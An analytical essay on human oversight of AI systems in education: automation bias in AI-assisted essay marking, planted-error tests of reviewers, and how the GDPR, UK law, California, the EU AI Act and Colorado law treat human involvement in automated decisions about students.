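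The pilot is encouraging evidence that a second opinion from AI can help, particularly for beginners. But nobody in it saw the AI's score first, so it cannot show that marking before seeing the score works better. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, an experiment registered in 2025, was designed to compare teachers who see no AI grade, an AI grade, or an AI grade with reasons. That comparison would show how much of the AI's influence on teachers' grading comes from the grade alone.

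Marking work before seeing the AI's mark probably helps less when the marker is unsure. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered reasoning problems before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale reduced the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 42%. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but the pattern is plausible, since an examiner who hesitates between 5 and 8 is easily persuaded by a program that gives 8.

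These are also the essays that exam boards are most likely to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied questions on which an AI model had little confidence. Seeing the model's leading answers made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing them didn't meaningfully improve accuracy, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not. This supports the practice in Texas, where the people who score doubtful answers don't see the engine's score, although the study was not about education.

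### How many wrong marks a review corrects

Suppose a program marks 100,000 essays and gets 4,000 of them (4%) wrong. An exam board has people review a random quarter of the essays, which includes about 1,000 of the wrong marks. If the reviewers catch and correct 60% of those, or about 600, then about 3,400 wrong marks stand.

If people review every essay and still catch 60% of the errors, they correct 2,400 and leave 1,600. In general, if N is the number of essays, e the share marked wrongly, r the share of errors that reach a reviewer and c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, the number of wrong marks left is

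N × e × (1 − r × c)

| Review | Wrong marks corrected | Wrong marks left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,000 |
| A random quarter of the essays | 600 | 3,400 |
| A quarter chosen so that it contains half the errors | 1,200 | 2,800 |
| Every essay | 2,400 | 1,600 |

If reviewers check a random quarter of the essays, a student who got the wrong mark has only a 15% chance of having it corrected. If the program can flag its doubtful marks, the board can double this chance without reviewing more essays, as the third row shows. But wrong marks that the program gave with high confidence would then be even less likely to be corrected.

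The last row assumes that reviewers work equally well with four times as many essays. That is unlikely unless the board hires more reviewers. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies how governments use algorithms, says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that human overseers in general have many cases and little time. If the share of errors caught fell from 60% to 15%, reviewing every essay would correct 600 wrong marks, the same number as carefully reviewing a quarter of the essays. Students would be no better off, although the board could truthfully advertise that a person had reviewed every mark.

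Reviewers can also replace a right mark with a wrong one. In the example, the program marks 96,000 essays correctly. If reviewers see all of these and wrongly change 1%, they create 960 new errors, raising the total from 1,600 to 2,560. At 2.5%, they create 2,400, exactly as many as they correct. There would then be as many wrong marks as with no review, although some of them would go to different students.

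### Accuracy or deference

Schools and vendors can easily measure the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A low rate may mean that the program is accurate or that the reviewers defer to it. Take two exam boards that each have people review 100,000 marks:

| | Board A | Board B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks before review | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 15% |
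| Marks changed | 900 | 900 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong marks left | 100 | 5,100 |

The override rate is the same, but Board B leaves 51 times as many students with a wrong mark. For simplicity, this example assumes that reviewers never change a right mark. The tutors' high approval rate in the 2025 Eedi trial is similarly ambiguous, since it could mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors were hurried.

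Reviewers can reasonably agree with a model most of the time. In *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, teachers classified exam questions by the kind of thinking they required, with help from a model that was right 95% of the time. The teachers tended to follow its suggestions, and their accuracy improved. It would be unreasonable to ask them to disagree more often just to show that they were in charge.

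An exam board can plant errors to test whether reviewers rarely change the program's marks because the marks are accurate or because the reviewers defer to the program. It could take, say, 200 essays whose correct marks senior examiners have already agreed on, attach wrong marks and mix the essays into the reviewers' normal work. Reviewers would correct about 180 of them at Board A and about 30 at Board B. The board can then estimate how often the program is wrong by dividing the ordinary override rate by the share of planted errors caught, which gives 0.9% / 0.90 = 1% for Board A and 0.9% / 0.15 = 6% for Board B.

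If the board plants only obvious errors in the test, such as a mark of zero on a six-page essay, it will overestimate its reviewers. The planted errors should resemble those the program makes and include marks that are both too harsh and too lenient, since Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label affected harsh and lenient marks differently. The board should also include some correct marks to see how often reviewers wrongly change them. Two hundred essays with planted errors give a fairly rough estimate. If reviewers catch 120 of the errors, or 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%.

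Reviewers should know that the board plants errors but not which essays contain them, because they might reasonably resent a secret test. Knowing about the test may make them more alert, so the result would apply only while the testing continues, which matters little if it is permanent. In an experiment outside education, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of people warned about AI errors later reported noticing some, compared with 82% of the others. But noticing that a system makes errors is easier than correcting a particular one. The board must also make sure that no planted mark reaches a student.

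A single teacher with thirty essays can't run such a test, but she can mark five before looking at the program's marks and compare the two. Five essays are far too few to estimate an error rate, but a difference of three marks on one of them is a good reason to read the other twenty-five more carefully.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Many policies let governments use algorithms if a person oversees them. Green (2021) argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. In Green's view, the policies can also make things worse, because they make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let vendors and public agencies avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

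Suppose a college wants to buy a placement tool, and its maths teachers object that nobody has shown that the placements help students. The college replies that an adviser will confirm every placement. This doesn't show that the placements help, but it may end the discussion. A year later, a student learns that she spent a term in the wrong course. The vendor says the adviser made the decision, and the adviser says he had two minutes for each student and only the tool's result to go on.

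Green would require two steps before an agency uses an algorithm. The agency would have to show that the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process. The college would therefore need evidence that advisers notice bad placements, not just a statement that "an adviser will confirm every placement."

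One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. In the example with 100,000 essays, a full review that catches 60% of the errors still spares 2,400 students a wrong mark. This reply holds if the exam board would use the program anyway. But if the board adopts the program only because of the promise of human review, we should compare the results with those the board would have got without the program. Human examiners make mistakes too, so that comparison could favour either side. Much of the disagreement between Green and defenders of human review depends on which comparison they make.

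Another reply is that Green's claim about people's abilities is too general. The trainee teachers in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* marked better with AI, and the experienced teachers did at least as well as before. However, this doesn't show that people catch the AI's errors, since the trainees may have improved just by moving their scores towards the AI's more accurate ones. The evidence so far on teachers and tutors supports the narrower claim that people miss many errors, and that how many they miss depends on the task and on what they see first.

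Institutional review also has weaknesses. A school board that votes on a long technical justification may understand less about marking than the teachers who would use the program. Approving a justification in advance also can't reveal faults that appear later. A teacher, not the state's earlier trials, caught the faulty essay scores in Massachusetts. Green's proposal is therefore more convincing as an addition to human review than as a replacement for it. The proposal makes the institution responsible for checking that its reviewers have the time, information and authority to do the review it says they do.

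### Legal tests of human involvement

Data protection law has to make a similar distinction, because some of its protections apply only to fully automated decisions. If any click by a person counted as involvement, an organisation could avoid those protections by having someone click to approve each decision.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

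In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for a woman whom a bank then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal.

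The ruling concerned credit, but its reasoning may well apply to a company that calculates placement scores for colleges. Under the ruling, effective authority depends on whether the outcome really follows the score. The ruling does not explain how to distinguish deference from justified agreement, and a college whose careful advisers nearly always agree with an accurate tool might also have to explain itself. Results from tests with planted errors would help it do so.

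In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to clarify when organisations may use fully automated decisions. For example, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. The proposed text keeps the word "solely", so courts would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK GDPR to define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Assessing this involves considering, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can add detail through regulations. It also loosens the restrictions on solely automated decisions. Organisations may generally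 make them if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making, which took effect in January 2026, are the most specific about the reviewer. A person counts as involved only if they

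- know how to interpret and use the system's output,
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information, and
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The regulations cover significant decisions about education, including admission, suspension, expulsion, and credentials such as degrees and certificates. Ordinary course placement is not on the list. Companies have until January 2027 to comply with the rules on using automated systems for these decisions. The regulations apply only to for-profit businesses above a certain size, so they do not cover state schools or public universities.

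In a hypothetical case, an admissions officer at a large for-profit college sees a program's score for each applicant. She is allowed to admit anyone, but she has twenty seconds per applicant, doesn't open the files and rejects almost everyone who scores below 50.

| Law | Main question | Likely answer for this officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR after the SCHUFA ruling | Does the decision draw strongly on the score? | Yes, so the score itself may be an automated decision |
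| UK law after the 2025 Act | Is there meaningful human involvement? | Probably not, especially as the decision relies almost entirely on profiling |
| California's regulations | Does she understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the result? | No, because she looks only at the score |

Her formal authority to admit any applicant would not be enough under any of these laws. If the college gave her ten minutes and the whole file, the answers could change, even if she rejected the same applicants. Neither these laws nor the EU AI Act's separate duty of human oversight sets a minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An officer who carefully reads every file after seeing the score could therefore pass California's test and still miss most of the program's mistakes.

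## How legal duties change with a system's role

Data protection law protects students most when no person takes a meaningful part in decisions about them. The EU AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, so a program that proposes exam marks to a teacher falls into the same legal class as one that enters the marks without a teacher.

### How the EU AI Act sorts systems

The Act bans a few uses of AI, attaches strict duties to high-risk systems and leaves most other systems largely alone. The provider of an educational product can work out where it belongs by answering five questions in order:

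1. Is it an AI system? The Act's preamble leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people.
2. Does it infer students' emotions? The Act bans this in education, except for medical or safety reasons.
3. Does its intended purpose include one of the four educational uses on the high-risk list? If not, the strict duties do not apply.
4. Does it profile students? If so, it is high-risk without exception.
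5. If it does not profile them, does it qualify for one of four exemptions?

The ban on inferring emotions has applied since February 2025. A program that watches students through their webcams and reports to the teacher which ones look bored is illegal in an EU school. The European Commission reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data. Examples in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count faces, posture and the way someone types as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. Software that infers a student's frustration from her messages to a chatbot is therefore probably legal, even though it may give the teacher the same information.

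The four high-risk uses in education are:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or course, or assigning students to one
- evaluating what students have learned
- assessing the level of education a student will receive or can access
- monitoring students during tests to detect prohibited behaviour.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses is exhaustive, so a system can greatly affect students and still be outside it. High-risk systems remain legal. The Act has no equivalent of Ofqual's ban on AI as the sole marker, so an exam board in the EU could let software mark alone if it met the Act's requirements and other laws allowed it.

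### Exemptions and profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list if it does one of four limited tasks. The draft guidelines give an educational example of each:

| Exempt task | Example |
|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by the school grade a child is applying for |
| Improving the result of work a person has finished | Checking a teacher's exam paper for ambiguous wording |
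| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter | Pointing out that a teacher has suddenly marked a group of students much lower than usual |
| Preparing for an assessment | Suggesting questions a teacher could ask to find out whether a student is ready for a course |

These exemptions do not apply to a system that profiles people. Predicting whether a student will pass college maths is profiling, but sorting students by age is not necessarily. The Commission expects that systems on the education list will often profile students, so the exemptions will mostly apply to tools that organise files or check teachers' work.

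One of the Commission's examples is hard to reconcile with this. A human supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online test and asks an AI system to confirm or refute the suspicion. The system analyses how the student typed and moved the mouse, then reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts this system because it improves on something a person has already done. But it uses personal data to evaluate the student's behaviour, which looks like profiling, and its report could easily persuade a supervisor who was unsure.

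Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. Before selling the system, they have to document their reasons and register it in a public EU database, which a school can check before buying. National authorities can review the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system has to:

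- identify and reduce its risks, and keep doing so while it is in use
- use suitable training data and examine them for bias
- document how the system works and make it keep logs
- give schools instructions that cover its accuracy and limits
- design it so that people can oversee it
- make it accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

The deployer, such as a school, must follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must tell students when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. A public school must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. If a decision based on the output significantly harms a student, she can ask the school to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

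Article 14 sets out the duty of human oversight in more detail. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. These requirements are sensible, but they mostly concern what a person is able to do. The Greek teachers who reviewed a wrong mark were free to choose any other, yet on average their marks were still some way from the fair one.

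The provider of an educational system also checks its own compliance. The Act doesn't require an independent body to examine an essay-marking system before an exam board uses it, although authorities can investigate later.

### Why adding a teacher does not change the class

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission says that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system as high-risk, even when a person makes the final decision, because it does not change the system's purpose. A vendor therefore cannot take a placement tool off the high-risk list by adding a button for an adviser to approve each result.

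There are good reasons why a person's approval does not change a system's legal class. A provider must classify its system before selling it, when it cannot know how carefully advisers will read the results. If approval did change the class, a vendor could avoid the strict duties by changing one setting. The experiments on human review also suggest that approval often provides less protection than it seems to.

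Human involvement can still help to show that a system's task is limited enough for an exemption, but the Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly. A task is preparatory if the system gives a person general information, but not if it produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case. A program that shows an adviser the entry requirements for advanced statistics could therefore be exempt, but not one that recommends placing a particular student in the introductory course. Scoring or ranking applicants is also more than a narrow procedural task. At Virginia Tech, a model scores application essays alongside a human reader, and staff make every admissions decision. A European university that did the same would probably still have a high-risk system because of the scoring.

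The draft treats systems that evaluate learning as high-risk only when the assessment is summative rather than formative. Summative assessment includes marks during the year that contribute to the final grade. A learning assistant might give students feedback and also write a report with grades at the end of each unit. If the teacher uses those reports to decide the final grades, the assistant is high-risk, although most of its work is formative.

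The Commission assesses linked systems as one system. A company might sell one module that turns handwritten essays into text, another that scores them and a third that converts the scores into course levels. It could not claim an exemption for the first module as a file converter, because the scores depend on the text it produces. A component can be exempt only if it is separable and does not feed results into the decision.

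The legal duties attached to a system depend on the purpose that its provider states, but a school may use the product differently. Under the Act, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A school that started using a practice platform's mastery estimates for final grades could therefore become a provider in law and have to document software that it did not build and may not understand.

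The European Commission's page for the guidelines still presents the May text as a draft for consultation, and no final version appears to have been published by early December 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a company that writes about compliance, the consultation closed on 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that national authorities are expected to follow them, so providers have good reason to take them seriously.

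### The eight test systems under the draft

| System | Likely status | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson-planning assistant | Outside the high-risk list | A teacher uses it to mark work that counts |
| Teacher dashboard | Outside | Its reports help to determine final grades |
| Adaptive maths platform | Outside, with some doubt | Its estimates count towards a grade or decide who enters a higher course |
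| Course recommender | Outside if it advises students | A college uses it to decide which level a student may take |
| Dropout risk score | Probably outside | A school uses it for admission or course placement |
| Essay marker | High-risk if the mark counts towards a final grade | It only comments on drafts |
| Course placement tool | High-risk | It only suggests questions for an adviser to ask |
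| School assignment system | High-risk if it is an AI system | It only carries out rules written by people |

A course recommender's status depends on who receives the recommendation. When a program suggests courses to a student based on her interests and goals, the Commission considers it outside the high-risk list because she makes her own choice. When a college receives the same program's recommendation of which level suits her, the program is high-risk. This rule gives a sensible result in the earlier case of one recommender at two colleges, because the adviser at the second college can refuse the student's request.

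The draft's examples do not include a dropout risk score. The closest is a learning analytics platform that tracks students' engagement and progress for teachers, which the Commission places outside the high-risk list. A system like Wisconsin's, which labelled students red based partly on family income and race, might therefore carry no high-risk duties if schools used it only to offer help. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply.

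School assignment systems are harder to classify than the Commission's draft suggests. The Commission says that a system that assigns children by address, catchment area, available places and siblings is profiling them, which rules out an exemption. But the draft says elsewhere that sorting people by simple characteristics is not necessarily profiling, and it is unclear why measuring the distance to a school evaluates anything about a child. The procedure that matched Amira, Ben and Chloe to two schools may not be AI under the Act, since it only applied rules that people had written. If so, a city could decide every child's school automatically without having any duties under the Act.

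### When more authority brings fewer duties

The next table compares the legal status of five systems with their position on the five-step scale:

| System | Step | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A maths platform picks each exercise unless the teacher replaces it | 4 | Outside |
| A program proposes exam marks, and a teacher must confirm each one | 3 | High-risk |
| A detector automatically opens a misconduct case over a homework essay unless staff stop it | 4 | Probably outside |
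| Exam software flags suspicious moments for staff to examine | 2 | High-risk |
| A program calculates a weighted average of marks for the teacher to use in a final grade | 2 | On the list, but exempt |

The first two rows are easy to defend because the legal duties here depend on the stakes, and an exam mark matters far more than one exercise. But a rule based only on each system's purpose may not account for the effect of a year of exercises that are too easy.

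The Commission reads "during tests" as meaning supervised tests, so the rule does not cover checking homework for plagiarism. The same reasoning would apply to AI-writing detectors used on homework. This exclusion is troubling because a student accused over an essay written at home may face the same penalty as one accused in an exam hall, and on weaker evidence, since nobody watched her write it.

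A court might also disagree with the Commission about adaptive tutors. The Act's high-risk list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which fairly describes software that checks a student's answers and then picks her next exercise. The Commission limits the entry to summative assessment, which greatly narrows the effect of that phrase. Its reading avoids burdening every practice app with duties designed for exams, but a student's lawyer could use the Act's wording to make a serious argument against it.

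The draft is inconsistent about personalised learning. Paragraph 224 excludes adaptive systems that adjust the difficulty of course material from the high-risk list. In paragraph 227, which concerns a different high-risk use, the Commission treats systems as high-risk when they support a personalised pathway by determining the "level of course, programme, or training module" that students follow next.

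Suppose a platform moves a student from fractions to equations once its estimate of her mastery reaches 0.7. Under paragraph 224 it seems to have adjusted the difficulty of her work, but under paragraph 227 it may have chosen her next module. One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to ask whether the choice limits what she can study later. By that test, the platform is adjusting her practice if it can return her to fractions tomorrow, but deciding her level if it places her on a lower track for the year. The draft's other examples for paragraph 227, such as moving to the next grade or a higher-level course, support this reading. But the words "training module" make it uncertain, and a provider that guesses wrongly could sell a high-risk system without meeting any of the duties.

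### When the duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk educational systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports, giving schools and providers more time to prepare. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The EU said one reason for the delay was the late arrival of the technical standards that providers need to show compliance.

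According to Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, systems already on the market before the new deadline have to comply only once their design changes significantly. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A city could therefore run an older school assignment system for more than two and a half years after the new deadline before the duties applied to it.

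The amendment also changed two smaller duties. Providers and deployers now have to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original text required them to ensure it. Providers of exempted systems still have to register them but can submit less information.

### Colorado's rule for consequential decisions

Colorado bases legal duties on the decision that a system influences. In May 2026, the state replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The new law applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

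The law covers a system if its output materially influences a consequential decision. In education, a consequential decision is one that relates to a person's access to, eligibility for or selection for enrolment or another educational opportunity. The output materially influences the decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking students or recommending an option. The law explicitly excludes "classroom personalization" and routine student support that does not influence a consequential decision.

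The law therefore doesn't cover the adaptive maths platform or a dropout score that only leads to an offer of tutoring. It does cover a placement tool, even if an adviser confirms the results. Whether it covers essay marking is less clear. One mark among many may not affect access to anything, but a mark that decides who enters the advanced course probably does.

Software that assigns students to schools is easier to classify under Colorado's law than under the EU's, because Colorado's law does not depend on a definition of AI. It covers technology that uses personal data and computation to help with a decision about someone, with exceptions for tools such as calculators and certain spreadsheets. It can therefore cover a program that applies fixed admission rules.

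Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that Colorado's rules are very different from California's. California's rules exclude a system if a qualified person meaningfully reviews its output before deciding. In Colorado, a system is covered if its output guides or assists the decision and has a material influence on it.

Suppose a Colorado college uses a program that places a student in remedial maths and keeps her out of the college-level course. The college must disclose in advance that it uses such a program, and a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of the decision, it must explain in plain language what it decided and what role the program played. The student can then ask for a human review and have the college correct wrong personal data, such as her high school average. The right to correction does not cover the program's prediction.

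The law sets a fairly demanding standard for the reviewer, who must be trained, consider the available primary evidence and have the authority to change the decision. The reviewer also must not "default to the system output", a rule that directly addresses automation bias. But the college owes the student a review only after an unfavourable decision and only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase colleges could use to refuse.

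Schools covered by the federal student records law, FERPA, can use their existing procedures for notices, corrections and complaints if these give families a reasonable way to ask for reconsideration. This saves schools from building a second system, but families may have to dispute a prediction through a procedure designed for correcting records. Students cannot sue under the new law because only the state's attorney general can enforce it. Before doing so, the attorney general usually has to give a school or company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

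The Colorado Attorney General's office must adopt detailed rules before January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The August draft proposed standards for material influence, explanations and human review (Byte Back, 2026). The rules were still an interim draft at the hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to comply. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw wanted a binding delay of at least a year.

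### Duties at each of the five steps

The table below separates existing law from proposals for schools and legislators. "EU" marks a duty under the AI Act that will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027, and "Colorado" marks a duty that will apply to consequential decisions from January 2027. Neither law requires the proposals.

| Duty | 1: assists | 2: informs | 3: recommends | 4: decides unless overruled | 5: human review only on appeal |
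|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a system takes part in the decision | None | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado |
| Explanation of an unfavourable result | None | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado | Law: EU, Colorado |
| Validity: evidence that the output is accurate | None | Law: EU | Law: EU | Law: EU | Law: EU |
| Validity: evidence that acting on the output helps students | None | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |
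| Independent audit before use | None | None | Proposal | Proposal | Proposal |
| Appeal to a person who can change the result | None | Law: Colorado | Law: Colorado | Law: Colorado | Law: Colorado |

The legal duties are the same from step 2 to step 5 because under both laws they depend first on what the decision is about. EU data protection law adds a right to human intervention for some fully automated decisions, most clearly at step 5. The AI Act lets a student complain to an authority that supervises AI systems but does not re-mark essays.

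A college should have to show what happens to students after placement, as well as how often a placement tool's predictions come true, because the remedial placements in the New York experiment showed that evidence of accuracy is not enough. At steps 3 and 4, the college could also test whether its reviewers notice wrong results, which would provide the kind of evidence Green wants before an agency relies on human oversight.

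An independent audit would cost more, and small schools could not pay for one themselves, so it makes most sense for a placement tool or exam marker that many schools share. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, replaced a 2024 law that would have required impact assessments with one that does not, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

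If the Commission's reading holds, none of the legal duties in the table apply to the adaptive maths platform, even though it is at step 4. A student it has kept on fractions for a month would have no right to an explanation under either law, and would get one only if her school chose to give it.

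## Whether one scale is enough

The five-step scale ranks the adaptive maths platform above a program that proposes exam marks for a teacher to confirm, so a school that used the scale to decide which product to examine first would choose the wrong one. It is therefore fair to ask whether a single scale is worth having.

### The case for a single scale

The scale is quick to use. A deputy head with only one afternoon to review forty products can ask of each one what would still happen to students if the responsible staff were away. She can then see which products can change something for a student before any staff member has checked.

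The scale also gives a first idea of who should answer for a bad result. If a program recommends an unsuitable course (step 3) and an adviser enrols the student in it, we can ask the adviser why. At step 4, we would ask the person responsible for monitoring the placements. At step 5, we would ask the college, not an adviser who never saw the placement, because the college chose to have nobody check placements unless a student appealed.

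Finally, the scale can reveal an easily missed handover of grading decisions from teacher to software. Codio's *The LLM Rubric Auto-grader*, a guide to a platform for programming courses, describes two ways to have a language model grade students' work. If a teacher picks the assessment in the "Manually Graded" section of a menu, she can approve the grading before the student sees it. If she picks the one in the "Auto-Graded" section, the student clicks a button and gets the result immediately. Choosing the second option instead of the first moves the grade from step 3 to step 4 or 5, depending on whether anyone checks the results later.

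### Authority and stakes

One objection to using a single scale is that authority and stakes vary independently. To check this, the table lists a typical use for each of the eight test systems. The last column ranks them by stakes, from 1 (lowest) to 8 (highest).

| System and use | Step | What a wrong result may cost a student | How to undo it | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson-planning assistant drafts a worksheet for a teacher | 1 | Part of a lesson | The teacher corrects it in the next lesson | 2 |
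| Teacher dashboard shows who is stuck | 2 | Help with one topic | The teacher helps a few days later | 3 |
| Dropout risk score lists students for a counsellor | 2 | Months of support | Support can start late, but the months are gone | 5 |
| Course recommender shows a student a list | 3 | A course that would have suited her better | She switches early in the term | 4 |
| Essay marker proposes an exam mark, and a teacher must confirm it | 3 | A grade she needs for university | An examiner re-marks the essay | 7 |
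| Adaptive maths platform picks the next exercise unless the teacher replaces it | 4 | Ten minutes | The platform or the teacher picks a better one next | 1 |
| Course placement tool sets the level, with review only on appeal | 5 | A term in a remedial course | She appeals, but the term may be gone | 6 |
| School assignment system sends offers, with review only on appeal | 5 | Years at a school that suits her | Hardly possible once other schools are full | 8 |

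The eight systems form 28 pairs. Ranking by authority and ranking by stakes give the same order for 18 pairs and opposite orders for seven. In the other three, both systems are at the same step. Five of the seven disagreements involve the maths platform, which has a lot of authority over low-stakes decisions. The other two pair the course recommender with the dropout score and the essay marker with the placement tool.

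The ranking by stakes is a judgement, and other people would make it differently. Someone who cares most about whether mistakes can be undone might put the placement tool above the essay marker, because an examiner can still read the essay in August, but a student can't recover a term lost to a wrong placement. That would reduce the number of disagreements from seven to six. If we counted a year of maths exercises as one decision and moved the platform to between the recommender and the dropout score, four of the original seven would remain.

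"Independently" is therefore too strong, at least for these eight. But a close match between authority and stakes is not in itself good for students. If the exam board stopped asking teachers to confirm the marks, the essay marker would move to step 5. The number of disagreements would fall from seven to five, because a system making an important decision would now have high authority. Students would lose a check on their marks even though the scale had become a better guide to the stakes.

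The scale is not presented as a measure of stakes, but people who see a number from 1 to 5 beside a product's name are likely to read it as a measure of risk.

### Control and automation as separate dimensions

On the five-step scale, as on most of the scales it draws on, a person loses whatever authority the system gains. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman instead treats human control and computer automation as two separate dimensions, each of which can be low or high. In his framework, a highly automated system can still leave its users firmly in control.

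*Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) used this idea to sort the systems in 108 published studies. The paper rated automation by how complex a system's methods were and how many stages it took over, from gathering information to acting on it. It rated control as high if teachers or students could shape the output or decide what to do about it.

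| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | 32%, such as dashboards that users configure themselves | 47%, such as classroom assistants whose suggestions a teacher can reject |
| Low human control | 12%, such as fixed reports for students | 10%, such as automated grading |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

A single scale misses differences in how much control teachers have over a system. Two of the prediction systems in the review are at step 2 because they only inform. One learned from past students' data and gave educators warning reports that they could read but not adjust. The other let teachers configure the model and how it presented its results, so they had a say in what counted as a warning sign.

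The 47% is weak evidence about the products schools use. Alfredo and colleagues included only studies that involved teachers, students or other people concerned, so a company that consults nobody would not appear in the review. Just 9% of the studies covered the launch and monitoring of a finished system.

The two dimensions also classify some of the test systems poorly. Under the review's definitions, software that strictly follows fixed rules has low automation. A school assignment system, which decides where a child goes to school, could therefore share a quadrant with a fixed progress report.

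A more basic reply to Shneiderman's view is that if a placement program chooses the lower maths course and the adviser wants the higher one, only one choice can take effect. For that decision, more authority for the program means less for the adviser, and the five-step scale measures this. Control over everything around the decision is separate. In the New York placement experiment, teaching staff chose the cut-off but could hardly change any student's result, so their control was high over the first and low over the second. A rating of "human control" therefore needs to name the decision and the human.

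### Counting the learner's autonomy

The human in these comparisons is usually a teacher. Balzan, Angeli and colleagues (2026), in *Tools or crutches?*, also count what students keep or lose. They propose an "autonomy budget", which treats autonomy as a limited resource that people and machines in a classroom share. They distinguish three kinds:

- Cognitive autonomy is control over one's own thinking, such as planning a solution.
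- Epistemic autonomy is the ability to judge knowledge and its sources critically.
- Political autonomy is the ability to govern oneself and to question rules and those who set them.

Suppose a school wants to allow a chatbot in a beginners' programming course. Following Balzan and colleagues, its teachers would:

1. list the people and systems involved, including the chatbot
2. describe what autonomy each has now
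3. describe what will change, and which kinds of autonomy students might give up to the chatbot
4. discuss the likely gains and losses, and whether anyone would be left without a meaningful share
5. compare the situation before and after
6. decide on a policy, for example that students may ask about error messages but not for whole solutions.

The procedure uses descriptions instead of numbers. A new tool can increase total autonomy in the classroom and still leave some people with less. A student who no longer has to search documentation has more time to think about her program, but she may also stop judging which sources to trust. Balzan and colleagues therefore reject the assumption that everyone gains, and the overall result for people may be positive, zero or negative.

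They compare three uses of the same language model. A student who looks up a fact loses little except some practice in remembering. If she asks for the pros and cons of an idea, the model selects what she reads, and she may not know what it left out. If she asks for the solution to a programming exercise, she can run the code to check that it works, but she may not have learned anything.

All three uses are at step 1 of the five-step scale, because none of them concerns her standing. Scales of automation don't separate them either. Balzan and colleagues point out that a language model produces even a spelling suggestion without human intervention, so by that measure the suggestion is fully automated. The budget captures a difference that is very important in education but that a scale of decision authority was not designed to measure.

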